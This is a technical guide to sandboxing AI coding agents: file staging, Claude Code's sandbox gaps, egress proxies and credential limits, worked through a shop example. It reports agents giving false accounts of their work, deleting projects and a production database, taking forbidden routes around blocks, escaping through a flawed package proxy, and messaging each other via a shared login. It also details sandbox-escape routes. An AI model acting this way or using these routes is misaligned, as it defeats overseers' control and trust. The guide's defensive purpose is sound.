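A sandbox doesn't protect a project folder that the agent can write to, and a large study of reported accidents suggests that this matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is users' name for letting an agent run everything without asking.) The reports cover 13 harnesses, and 205 of the reports come from GitHub's issue trackers. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet caused any known harm.

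Among the 207 incidents and attacks, overwriting files was the most common kind of damage (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the project, and a sandbox limited to the project could often have prevented it. In most of the other cases, the agent damaged files it had permission to change.

Where a report recorded how the agent reacted to its mistake, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. Where the outcome of recovery was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

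Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, with many reports counted more than once. In 77 reports, shell commands bypassed a rule that applied only to the harness's own file tools. In 41, a sandbox either blocked something legitimate, such as a test suite, or left the damaged files exposed. One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

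Nobody knows how many sessions went well during the same period, so these figures can't give the rate of accidents. People are also more likely to report a dramatic loss than a small one. The study is most useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong, and 290 cases are plenty for that purpose.

### Staged writes

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent change anything it likes in a copy. YoloFS, the filesystem they built for Linux, sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. Let *B* be the files on the disk and *O* the agent's changes so far. When a command opens path *p*, it gets

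*O*(*p*) if the agent has changed *p*, and *B*(*p*) otherwise.

The agent sees its changes as if they had been made to *B*, but *B* stays the same. At the end of the session, the user reviews the list of changes and either commits them, which applies *O* to *B*, or discards *O*. The agent can't commit its own changes.

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux and common in containers, keeps changes in a separate layer. But it copies a whole file when a program renames it, and a single layer doesn't record which command made which change. YoloFS stores the contents of changed files separately from their names, so renaming copies nothing. It also keeps a journal of every change and marks a snapshot after each command. In a test with a one-gigabyte file, it read and wrote at speeds within 2% of the ordinary filesystem's.

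After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Caper, the approval system described earlier, also observes a command's effects before accepting them, but it evaluates one command at a time, while YoloFS keeps the whole session reversible.

A test of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code-formatting tool also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but accepted them as normal, for example by treating the deletion of the source folder as part of a deployment.

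Those three changes were still waiting for the user's review, and Zhong and colleagues count them as correctable, but no person took part in the test. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. After a long session in a real project, the user might face hundreds of changed files and approve them as carelessly as people approve permission prompts. The agent's own corrections are a firmer result because they don't depend on the user's review.

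On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 interruptions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Codex, which uses an ordinary sandbox, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so it was just as convenient for routine work, but YoloFS can also undo changes inside the project.

### Reading is a separate problem

Discarding staged changes can restore a deleted file but can't undo an agent or attacker reading a password, so YoloFS controls reads in advance. A user can set each folder to allow, deny or ask. If a command opens a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the exact path, and it refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time. The user can also save the answer as a rule. A prompt about a file gives the user more information than a prompt about a command. For example, it can show that a package in a routine build is trying to read the developer's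 login keys.

Claude Code and Cursor allow reading across the disk by default because even a simple test run reads system libraries, language tools and security certificates from many locations. Cursor's Workspace mode, introduced on October 1, 2026, permits those system paths but asks before the agent reads other files outside the project. Claude Code has a similar setting that blocks the home directory and other places where users keep files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so they remain readable if a user enables only the basic sandbox.

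File restrictions don't prevent leaks on their own, since a command can send out anything it can read, such as a key, without changing any file. Anthropic therefore insists on restricting the network as well. Restricting only the network isn't enough either, because the agent can alter programs or settings used outside the sandbox and get network access that way.

In the orders example, even a strict limit on reading files would not protect the production password, the most important secret, because a command can read it from an environment variable without opening a file. Claude Code can remove chosen variables before each sandboxed command starts, but the user has to name them. If the shop named this one, neither psql nor the original report-orders would have the password when run in the sandbox. The rebuilt report-orders from the previous section would still work if the sandbox let commands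 contact its service.

### A remote deletion

The shop's most serious risk is that the agent changes or deletes something in production. File limits barely affect the seven routes to production.

| Route to production | What file limits do |
|---|---|
| psql, curl, kubectl, or Python with either credential | nothing, once the command has the credential |
| deploy-staging, pointed at production by a setting | close it only if the setting is in a file the agent can't change |
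| report-orders, edited by the agent | close it if the program is outside the writable folders |

When psql deletes an order, the command on the developer's machine only sends data over a network connection. The deletion happens on the database server, outside the sandbox, and the server accepts it because the password is valid.

Staging can't reverse it either. If the developer discards every change from that session, the project returns to its earlier state, but the order is still gone. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock captures changes to files but not effects over the network. They suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user commits the session. That could work for a final message or upload, but an agent often needs the reply to one request to decide on the next.

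A virtual machine doesn't help if it contains the password and can connect to the database. Codex blocks network access by default, which would prevent the deletion. But it would also stop the original report-orders and deploy-staging from working inside the sandbox, because they need to reach the same database and cloud provider.

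## What still runs outside the sandbox

The shop could get report-orders and deploy-staging working again by using a Claude Code setting that runs them outside the sandbox. Commands and other parts of the harness can also run without the sandbox's limits in several other ways, some of which are on by default. The most common mistake, according to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

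### Which parts of Claude Code the sandbox covers

When a sandboxed Python script tried to edit report-orders, the kernel blocked it. The sandbox won't block the same edit if the agent makes it with Claude Code's own file-editing tool, because that tool is part of the harness process, which runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. Only the permission rules or whoever approves the action can block that edit.

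The table follows Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. A local tool server is a program on the developer's machine that gives the agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

| Part of a session | In the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's shell commands and the processes they start | yes, apart from the exceptions below | the operating system |
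| Shell commands of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) | yes, with the same settings | the operating system |
| Built-in tools for files and web pages | no | permission rules |
| Hooks, local tool servers and small helper commands | no | only the developer's own account |
| Control of the screen and its applications | no | an approval prompt for each application |
| Commands the developer types into Claude Code | usually not | only the developer's own account |

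The built-in tools are a smaller problem than tool servers. They perform fixed operations and don't start arbitrary code, so a rule that names a folder or a website describes their effects fairly well. A tool server can be any program. If the shop had installed one for querying PostgreSQL and given it the production password, the agent could change orders through it even though psql would fail in the sandbox.

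Plugins can also include mods, which run their own code inside Claude Code. On an individual account with no managed settings, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Installing a mod therefore requires as much trust as installing the harness.

Which tools a restriction covers also depends on where the developer writes it. If the sandbox settings block reading a password file, shell commands can't read it, but Claude Code's built-in reading tool still can. A permission rule against reading the file blocks both, because Claude Code copies the rule into the sandbox. It also copies rules that grant access, so a rule that lets the web tool fetch pages from a site also lets sandboxed commands connect to it.

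### Shell commands that leave the sandbox

The setting `excludedCommands` lists commands that Claude Code runs without file or network restrictions. The list is empty by default, but developers have good reason to add to it, because Docker doesn't work in the sandbox and most database clients can't connect from inside it, even to a permitted server.

Claude Code runs a line outside the sandbox only if every command on it matches an entry in its list of excluded commands. A line that changes folder or redirects output to a file always stays in the sandbox. However, Anthropic calls exclusion "a convenience, not a security boundary", and the check can't determine what an excluded program will do. Docker Compose, for example, starts a group of containers described in a project file. If the developer excludes it, the agent can edit that file and so decide what Docker does outside the sandbox.

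A developer can close this exception by leaving the list empty. If a tool needs access to only one more folder or website, the developer can often grant it with `filesystem.allowWrite` or `network.allowedDomains` and keep the tool in the sandbox. If a tool can't work in the sandbox at all, the developer can use an ask rule to require their approval for each run.

Excluding a command from the sandbox is reasonable when the agent can't change the program or the files it acts on, and when the arguments permit very little. The rebuilt report-orders, which only sends an order number to a separate service, would qualify if a permission rule also stopped the editing tool from changing it. The original version is a worse candidate because it runs with the production password.

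The second exception is a blocked command that the agent asks to rerun outside the sandbox. The request goes to the user for approval in manual mode and to the classifier in auto mode. If the user has switched off permission prompts, the command runs without review. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false makes Claude Code ignore these requests.

The retry is risky because it comes when the agent has a reason to look for another route. In the earlier study of published skills, agents that couldn't complete a task by the prescribed method often completed it by a forbidden one. If psql fails in the shop's sandbox, the request to retry may look like a fix for a technical fault, even though the sandbox blocked it as intended.

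An allow rule can remove even that review, because a rule that matches a command also approves its unsandboxed retry. If a developer in manual mode has allowed all Python commands, perhaps to avoid prompts during tests and probably without considering where the scripts would run, any Python script that fails inside the sandbox can run again outside it without a prompt. Switching off retries also prevents this. Developers who want to keep retries can add the ask rule `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which overrides allow rules and requires a prompt for every retry of a Bash command, even in auto mode.

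The last exception applies when the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing or the machine runs native Windows. By default, Claude Code then fails open and runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes it fail closed and exit at startup instead. If the sandbox passes the startup check but breaks while initializing, the session continues, and Claude Code refuses every command that should have run in the sandbox.

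When a harness fails open, commands that run outside the sandbox still go through the normal permission process, but a developer who thinks the sandbox is on may have relaxed those permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default denial applies here, because a developer notices a harness that won't start but may work for months without noticing that the sandbox is missing.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* combines the main settings in one configuration for organizations:

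```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

An administrator can deliver these lines as managed settings, which developers can't override. In recent versions, they also make Claude Code ignore exclusions that come with a repository, so downloading a project can't take commands out of the sandbox. Developers can still add exclusions in their own settings, because Anthropic provides no way to lock that list. An organization that wants no exclusions has to check its developers' machines or put a boundary around the whole harness.

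The configuration doesn't affect how many prompts developers get. Before version 2.1.324, released in November 2026, Claude Code ran most sandboxed commands without asking. It now applies the usual permission rules to them unless `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` is on. Developers who turned on the sandbox mainly to reduce interruptions may be tempted to write broad allow rules instead, and would then have the retry problem unless they also turned off retries.

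### Programs that are already running

A sandboxed command can still affect things outside the sandbox by sending a request to a program running outside it. For example, Docker's background service listens on a Unix socket and can start containers with access to the whole machine. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing a sandboxed command to use this socket effectively gives the command access to the host.

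On macOS, a developer can let sandboxed commands connect to local servers, but the setting gives them access to every port on the machine. A command could then act through a local debugger that accepts requests without a password. Another macOS setting lets sandboxed commands send requests to other applications, which some browser-based logins require, but it also lets them launch programs outside the sandbox without a prompt.

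These settings are off by default. Developers usually turn one on because a tool fails with an obscure error, and they may see the change as a compatibility fix. Before permitting a connection, a developer should consider what the program at the other end would let any client do. The small service behind deploy-staging would only install a finished build in staging, whereas the Docker daemon would carry out almost any request.

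### Project files that trusted programs act on later

A sandboxed command can also affect a program outside the sandbox without contacting it, by writing a project file that the program later acts on, as git does with the hooks described earlier. The developer's editor, a local tool server or Claude Code itself at its next start may also act on such a file. These programs run with the developer's access and cannot detect that an agent wrote the file.

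In the previous section, *W* was the set of paths that the sandbox lets commands change. Let *T* be the set of files that programs outside the sandbox execute or take settings from. The agent can influence those programs through files if

*W* ∩ *T* ≠ ∅.

A stronger sandbox doesn't help, because both the write and the later read are legitimate. In July 2026, Pillar Security reported this pattern in Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Punto Informatico's *Fuga dalla sandbox* reports that the agent had almost never broken the sandbox itself in these cases.

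The remedy is to make the overlap as small as possible. Blocking writes outside the project removes many files from *W*, including the startup files that a shell runs when the developer opens a terminal. The settings files inside the project remain in *W*. Some specify programs to start, and others set which commands need approval. The agent rarely has to change any of them to fix a bug, so making them read-only rarely interferes with its work.

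NVIDIA's security team lists three mandatory controls: restricting network connections, blocking writes outside the project, and blocking writes to configuration files. The third applies wherever the files are, because the danger comes from the program that will read them. NVIDIA also wants the harness to offer no way to approve such a change, so that the user has to make it by hand. Developers share these files through repositories, so one altered hook setting could affect everyone who downloads the project.

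Claude Code comes close to this rule for sandboxed commands. Besides git hooks and skills, it protects its own settings, the project's list of tool servers, shell startup files and the settings folders of two common families of editors. To lift the protection on any of these paths, a developer has to turn off file isolation entirely, and a repository's own settings can't do that.

The built-in editing tool runs outside the sandbox, so separate permission checks cover its changes. Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions, but NVIDIA wants such files protected because they can influence every later session. A permission rule against editing CLAUDE.md would apply to both the editing tool and shell commands.

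The protection sometimes makes switching branches fail. If a colleague's branch changes one of the project's skills, git has to replace a protected file when the agent switches to that branch, and the sandbox blocks it. With retries disabled, the developer has to switch branches in another terminal.

Protecting configuration files doesn't stop the agent from changing other files that later run outside the sandbox. It must be able to edit source code, tests and build files, and the developer will eventually run them. Suppose the agent finishes the fix for the order totals and the developer runs the tests in a normal terminal. The new code then runs outside the sandbox, with the production password in its environment. The developer could read the changes first or run the tests in the sandbox. Removing the password from that terminal would be more reliable than either, because it doesn't depend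 on spotting a problem in the code.

### Putting the whole harness inside a boundary

Running Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or the separate sandbox runtime puts its file tools, hooks and local tool servers under the same limits as its shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends this for unattended work and says the shell sandbox isn't sufficient for it. Anthropic says to always use one of these environments if the user has switched off permission prompts.

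The effort ratings below are Anthropic's. The last column gives the usual consequences for a developer.

| Arrangement | What is inside | Setup effort | Editor, browser and local services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell sandbox | the agent's shell commands | minimal to low | editor and browser work as usual; commands often can't reach local services |
| Sandbox runtime | the whole Claude Code process | low | the same, but the limits also affect tool servers and hooks |
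| Development container | the project and its tools | medium | a compatible editor connects to it; the browser needs a forwarded port |
| Custom container | whatever the organization includes | medium to high | the developer has to arrange each connection |
| Virtual machine | a complete operating system | high | everything can move inside, including the editor and browser |
| Cloud session | a virtual machine run by Anthropic | none | services on the developer's machine are out of reach |

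The sandbox runtime uses the same mechanisms as the shell sandbox, so users don't have to manage a container. However, Claude Code can't run without write access to some of its own configuration. A session could use that access to add a hook or a tool server, which would run unrestricted the next time someone started Claude Code in the ordinary way. Anthropic advises users to block writes to important configuration paths and, after an unattended run, to review everything the session could have changed. It also advises installing the runtime outside any folder the session can write to, since an agent that could rewrite the runtime could remove the sandbox's restrictions.

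The runtime fails more safely than the shell sandbox. Without a settings file, it starts with no network access and almost no write access. If the file is invalid, it does not start.

If a container can write to a project folder on the developer's disk, an editor or git client outside the container still acts on what the agent writes there. NVIDIA recommends running the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, under a separate user account where possible. Even then, colleagues and build servers will use the code after the developer shares it.

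Arrangements other than the shell sandbox are also harder to enforce, because Claude Code cannot require them by itself. A team can put a container definition in its repository, but any developer can still start Claude Code outside the container. To prevent this, an organization needs device management or a list of software that may run on its machines.

### What this costs a developer

Web development shows why people keep making exceptions to the sandbox. To check the corrected order totals, the developer wants to edit the code, start the shop's website locally, open it in a browser and connect it to a test database. The website, browser and database normally communicate through localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself.

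In Claude Code's shell sandbox on Linux, each command has its own private localhost. If the agent starts a website with one command, neither the developer's browser nor the agent's next command can open it. The agent can start the site and test it within a single command, but a sandboxed command can't reach a test database that is already running in Docker. For that, Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox, which removes all its file and network limits even though the developer needs only one connection.

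A development container handles this better because the agent, the website and the test database can share one network. The developer forwards a port so the browser can display the site, and connects the editor to the container. But the image must contain every tool the project needs, and logins that open a browser window may need extra setup. If the project starts containers, giving the agent access to the host's Docker service would undo the development container's isolation. A virtual machine with its own Docker service avoids that, but the developer then has a second system to maintain.

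Every connection back to the developer's machine is also part of the boundary. A forwarded port that lets the browser display the test website adds little risk, but a shared home folder would bring back the credentials and startup files the container was supposed to exclude.

How much of this inconvenience is worth accepting depends on what the agent could damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the harm it could do, and reports that the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Better models make a failure less likely, and a boundary limits the harm if one happens.

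For the orders task, the shop could put the agent, the project and a test database in a development container, and keep the services behind report-orders and deploy-staging outside it. The container would need to reach those two services, the model provider and any sites the project downloads packages from. If the developer also copied the production password into the container to get psql working, the agent could change live orders once it connected to the production database.

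## Network proxies and lists of permitted destinations

An egress proxy is a relay that all outgoing traffic must pass through, and it blocks connections to destinations that aren't on a list. A command has to connect to the production database before it can change live orders, and the proxy can block that connection.

### One connection through the proxy

Suppose the tests for the order totals need a missing package, and the agent runs npm, a program that downloads JavaScript packages, in Claude Code's sandbox. The proxy runs on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation implies the following steps:

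1. npm reads the proxy's address from an environment variable and connects to the proxy instead of the package site.
2. npm asks the proxy for a connection to registry.npmjs.org.
3. The proxy compares that name with its lists of denied and allowed domains.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the site's numerical address and checks that as well.
5. The proxy connects to the address and relays data in both directions. npm and the site encrypt what they exchange, so the proxy can't read it.

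If the name or the address fails its check, npm gets an error message instead of a connection.

The list of allowed domains starts empty. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and approval opens them for that command only. If the user switched off permission prompts, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through unless the user or an administrator has also made the list strict.

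The environment variable helps programs find the proxy but doesn't confine them, because the agent can unset it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, therefore insists on enforcement in the network itself. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) likewise argues that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point where it is enforced. Claude Code's sandbox ensures this by giving commands no other route to the network, so database clients that ignore the variable can't connect from inside the sandbox.

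According to OpenAI, a developer who turns on network access in Codex without turning on the separate proxy feature gives commands direct, unrestricted access to the network. Tests can catch mistakes like this. In *Permission Denied*, a study of how coding agents perform under security restrictions, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) confirmed before each run that every restriction was active.

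### Name lookups, private addresses and the metadata address

Administrators usually list permitted destinations by domain name, because the IP addresses behind a service change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, rejects rules based only on addresses for this reason. But the network delivers traffic to addresses, so a list of names also needs rules for translating names into addresses.

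Looking up a domain name can leak data even if no connection follows, because the request normally travels to a server run by the domain's owner, who can read any text in the name. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a misconfigured lookup service, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The remedy is to let only the proxy make lookups. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each agent job in a microVM without a network card, so the job can't send lookups itself. The proxy on the host looks up a name only after checking that it is permitted.

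The lookup may also return an address inside the organization's network. A domain's owner decides which address it points to, and the proxy can often reach internal services that an outsider can't. Some of these services accept any request that comes from inside the network.

Products treat private addresses differently. Codex blocks them by default, even when a permitted name resolves to one, unless the user lists the exact address. Tracekit Box refuses them even if they are on the list. Claude Code refuses names that resolve to the developer's own machine but connects to permitted names elsewhere on the internal network. Claude Code's approach suits the shop if its report-orders service has a private address. However, a wildcard covering all the shop's internal names could also allow connections to the production database, so the shop should list the service by its full name.

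A rule for private ranges doesn't cover the cloud metadata address, usually 169.254.169.254, which is in a separate range called link-local. A virtual machine in a cloud can request its own configuration from this address, and the response often includes temporary credentials for a cloud account. Any process on the machine may be able to make this request without a password. If the shop moved its container to such a machine, the agent could obtain a credential that nobody had put in the container.

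Claude Code blocks a permitted name if it resolves to the metadata address. This check doesn't apply when a command uses the numerical address directly or when a company's own proxy looks up the name, so an explicit deny entry for the address is sensible. *Arctic-SWE* also tests whether metadata addresses are blocked. Each sandbox tries to contact three of them when it starts, and the run fails if any responds.

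Finally, a domain's owner can change the address between the proxy's check and its connection, a technique known as DNS rebinding. Let *N* be the permitted names, *B* the forbidden addresses and *a* the address that a lookup returns for the name *h*. The proxy should connect only if

*h* ∈ *N* and *a* ∉ *B*,

and it must then use that same *a* without a new lookup. Tracekit Box does this for each connection. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up every permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps those addresses for the whole run. That is simpler, but a service that moves during a long session becomes unreachable. OpenAI describes Codex's own check as best-effort and advises anyone who expects hostile lookups to add controls at a lower level of the network.

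### Host names or whole requests

Almost all web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind https addresses. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that, to a sandbox that watches system calls, installing a package and sending secrets to an attacker both look like a connection to some address on port 443. A proxy that sees the host name can distinguish the package site from the attacker's site, but not a download from an upload to the same site.

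The proxy also has to rely on a name that the program supplies. Large delivery networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can sometimes name a permitted site to the proxy while sending an encrypted request for another. Anthropic acknowledges that this technique, called domain fronting, can defeat Claude Code's built-in proxy. Tracekit Box requires the name given to the proxy to match the name in the unencrypted start of the TLS connection. This check detects a mismatch between those two names, but not a different name inside the encrypted part.

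A decrypting proxy can also read the encrypted part of a request. It presents the program with its own certificate for the requested site, decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real site. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI model in sandboxes, describes such a proxy. The proxy applies an ordered list of rules on host, path and HTTP method (the kind of action requested, such as GET to retrieve something or DELETE to remove it), then prepared rules for common package sites, and denies everything else. When it refuses a request, it returns the reason, so the program fails at once instead of hanging.

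| | Host-name proxy | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|
| What it can check | host name, port and address | also the method, path and content of each request |
| Typical rule | allow this site | allow downloads from one part of this site |
| Setup | a list of names | also a new certificate authority that every program must trust |
| What stops working | programs that can't use a proxy | also programs that insist on a particular certificate |
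| What its operator can read | which sites the agent contacted | everything sent, including source code and passwords |

The proxy's certificates take the most work because programs accept them only if they trust the authority that issued them, and not all programs on a machine use the same list of trusted authorities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes installing the authority in the lists used by the operating system and individual language runtimes, then configuring the common package managers to use it. Programs with their own lists needed extra work. For example, kubectl usually checks a cluster's certificate against one stored in its settings. Programs that accept only a certificate fixed in advance don't work when the proxy decrypts their traffic.

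The proxy reduces privacy for everyone whose traffic passes through it. It can read the agent's conversation with the model, the project's code and any password in a request, and its logs may retain them. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could impersonate any site to a program that trusts the authority. The shop should therefore install the authority only in the agent's container, not on the developer's whole machine, where it would also affect personal browsing and banking.

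Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting turns decryption on, mainly so that the proxy can replace a placeholder with a real credential, but the proxy still doesn't filter the contents. Organizations that want to inspect the contents of requests have to connect their own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and address check don't apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so it has to provide equivalents of all three.

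### Both proxies in the orders example

The original deploy-staging program contacts the cloud provider directly. To let it work in the container, the shop would have to permit the provider's host, which also accepts the request that deletes a production server. Either curl or a Python script could send that request with the cloud token, and a proxy that filters by host name would relay the connection because the host is permitted.

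A decrypting proxy could apply narrower rules. In this invented policy, the provider puts the name of the environment in the path:

```
# The first matching rule applies.
allow  GET   api.cloud.example   /environments/staging/*
allow  POST  api.cloud.example   /environments/staging/deployments
deny   *     *                   *
```

The agent could inspect staging and install code there, but the proxy would refuse any request about production, whichever program sent it.

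| Route to production | Host-name proxy | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|
| psql, or Python with the database password | closed if the database isn't on the list | the same |
| curl, or Python with the cloud token | open once the provider's host is on the list | closed by the rules above |
| kubectl | closed if the cluster isn't on the list | the same, or limited to chosen requests |
| deploy-staging, pointed at production | open | closed by the rules above |
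| report-orders, edited by the agent | closed only if the database is unreachable, which also disables the program | the same |

The policy works only because this provider's paths separate the two environments. Many services put the target or the action in the request body, so the proxy has to parse that service's format. Anthropic built such a proxy for git in the cloud version of Claude Code, and says it checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the branch set for the session. Building this for one widely used program is reasonable, but maintaining it for every service an organization uses would be a lot of work.

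Database connections are even harder to restrict. PostgreSQL clients don't send web requests, so rules about methods and paths don't apply to them. If the shop let the container connect to the production database, the agent could do anything the password permits.

The rebuilt wrappers avoid both problems. Their services run outside the container and contact the cloud provider and the database from there, so neither has to be on the container's list of permitted destinations. A proxy that filters by host name is then enough to stop psql, curl, kubectl and Python from reaching production. Decrypting traffic is easier to justify when the agent has to use a broad service directly, such as a code-hosting site.

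### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If a sandbox doesn't limit file access, a command can get around its network limits by altering files that programs outside the sandbox use. Claude Code lets a user turn off file limits while keeping the list of permitted domains. Even if an administrator locks that list, the lock doesn't prevent this workaround, because it applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

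Stricter file limits can't replace network limits either. The shop can hide login keys from the agent, but it can't hide the project's source code, because the agent has to read the code to fix it. Only a network limit can keep that code on the machine.

Commands excluded from the sandbox also bypass the proxy. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* runs GitHub's command-line client outside the sandbox so that the client can read its token while sandboxed commands can't. It relies on a person to confirm each command that changes something on GitHub. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a maintainer who watches every session, but it would be a poor choice for an unattended run.

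### Permitted sites that accept uploads

Data can still leak through permitted connections, as Anthropic warns, and the risk depends on what the permitted sites do with the data they receive. Anyone can open an account on a site like github.com and publish files there, so an agent following an injected instruction could upload the shop's code to an attacker's account. A proxy that filters only by host name wouldn't block the upload, because every account on the site shares the same host name.

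Ready-made lists often include sites that do far more than distribute packages. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset for the cloud version of Codex with about 70 domains that builds commonly need. Most are package sites, but the list also includes github.com, azure.com and google.com.

The same page offers an option to allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally only retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the address in a GET request can still contain short text such as a password. On a reputable package site, that text would probably end up in private logs that an attacker couldn't read. The limit is therefore worth having when the list contains only a few such sites, but is much less useful if it includes a site that lets its users see visitors' requests.

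Some download services also forward requests to other sites. The public Go package proxy, for example, fetches code from other sites on request, and Ghosh warns that a service like this can pass project data on to them. Tracekit Box restricts which hosts the agent may contact but doesn't check what the agent sends them.

Even a service that never receives a secret can provide more than its users intended. In one set of programming tests that *Avalon-M1* describes, the public Go proxy would supply later versions of the project the agent was supposed to fix, including the answer. The access policy therefore has to fit the task as well as the host. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) cite agents that used a package mirror's shared login to leave messages for one another. They compared eight frameworks for testing coding agents, including their own, and found that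 none fully prevents the misuse of permitted services.

### Permitted services with flaws

Permitted services usually have their own network access, which an agent can use if it exploits a flaw in one of them. OpenAI (2026) reported that this happened in July 2026, while it was testing models for hacking ability with some safeguards removed. The models' only permitted way out was a package proxy. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in it, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

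GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the lesson that an allowlist gives an agent "the reach of any destination it can take over". Let *D* be the permitted destinations, let *F* ⊆ *D* be those the agent can take over, and let *R*(*d*) be everything that destination *d* can contact. The agent can then reach

*D* ∪ ⋃ *R*(*d*), with the union over all *d* ∈ *F*.

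If it can take over something in *R*(*d*) as well, its reach grows again.

An administrator can make *F* smaller by repairing known flaws and blocking functions that the agent never needs, such as a package proxy's administration pages. Nobody can be sure that *F* is empty, though, so it is safer to make *R*(*d*) smaller too. GitLab recommends letting a package proxy contact only the package sites it serves, so taking over the proxy doesn't give access to the whole internet. GitLab also recommends monitoring any internal service that an untrusted program can reach, and treating it as if it were exposed to the internet. A package proxy's traffic is uniform, with short connections and small downloads, so unusual behavior should stand out.

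An agent fixing order totals has little reason to search for flaws in a package server, unlike the models in the July incident, whose task called for hacking. But limiting what a package proxy can contact takes little effort, and it also helps against a malicious package or a human intruder. The shop should give more attention to the two services behind its wrappers. The report-orders service can contact the production database, so a flaw in it would matter much more than one in a server that only stores public packages.

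### Private mirrors, separate phases and shorter lists

A private mirror is an organization's own copy of the packages it uses. In the Beam system, the network policy can send requests for public package sites to private mirrors or to selected snapshots of them, so the agent can install packages without contacting any outside site. The policy also records which sandbox made each request.

Package mirrors differ in how much they protect. One that retrieves missing packages on demand needs internet access, and the agent can influence what the mirror requests. A fixed snapshot needs no outside connection while the agent works, so taking it over would gain the agent very little. However, somebody has to update the snapshot, and an agent that needs a new package has to wait. A mirror should also not store anything for the agent, to prevent the message exchange that Houlamy and colleagues cite.

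Installing packages before the agent starts also lets it use them without internet access. The cloud version of Codex runs a setup script with full internet access to install what the project needs. It then removes the secrets that the script used and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default. But if the agent can edit the project's setup script and nobody reviews the change, the next setup will run the agent's code with access to both the internet and the secrets.

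Switching phases also requires closing old connections, or a program could keep using one it opened during setup. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* closes every connection made under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply, before the new policy takes effect.

An agent that needs to look something up on the web may be able to use stored pages instead of live ones. Codex's search tool normally returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which makes it harder for an attacker to place instructions where the agent will read them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI now also uses stored web material, with no live internet access, when training its most capable models.

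If the agent still needs live sites, the list should contain only the ones the task uses. *Avalon-M1* describes an audit mode that records what a policy would block but lets it through. The shop could run the build once in this mode to find the sites it needs. Because nothing is blocked during the trial, it should run without the agent or real secrets, and somebody should check the recorded sites before permitting them. An entry without a port permits every port on that host in Claude Code, but only the two standard web ports in Tracekit Box.

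Refused connections will still interrupt some tasks, and agents differ in whether they retry, find another method or stop. Claude Code offers to save a newly approved host for future sessions, so a short list can grow with each interruption unless somebody removes old entries.

With a package mirror, the list for the shop's container shrinks to four destinations: the mirror, the model provider and the two wrapper services. But the container's proxy doesn't filter traffic from code the agent deploys, because that code runs on the staging servers. If those servers can contact any site on the internet, deployed code can send out anything the agent could read in the container, so the shop needs a list for staging as well.

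## Credentials limited by scope, time and place

A proxy can refuse a request to a cloud provider, but if it lets the request through, the provider checks the attached credential and carries out the request if the credential permits it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database with a token that the company's founder had created for managing domain names.

### The PocketOS deletion

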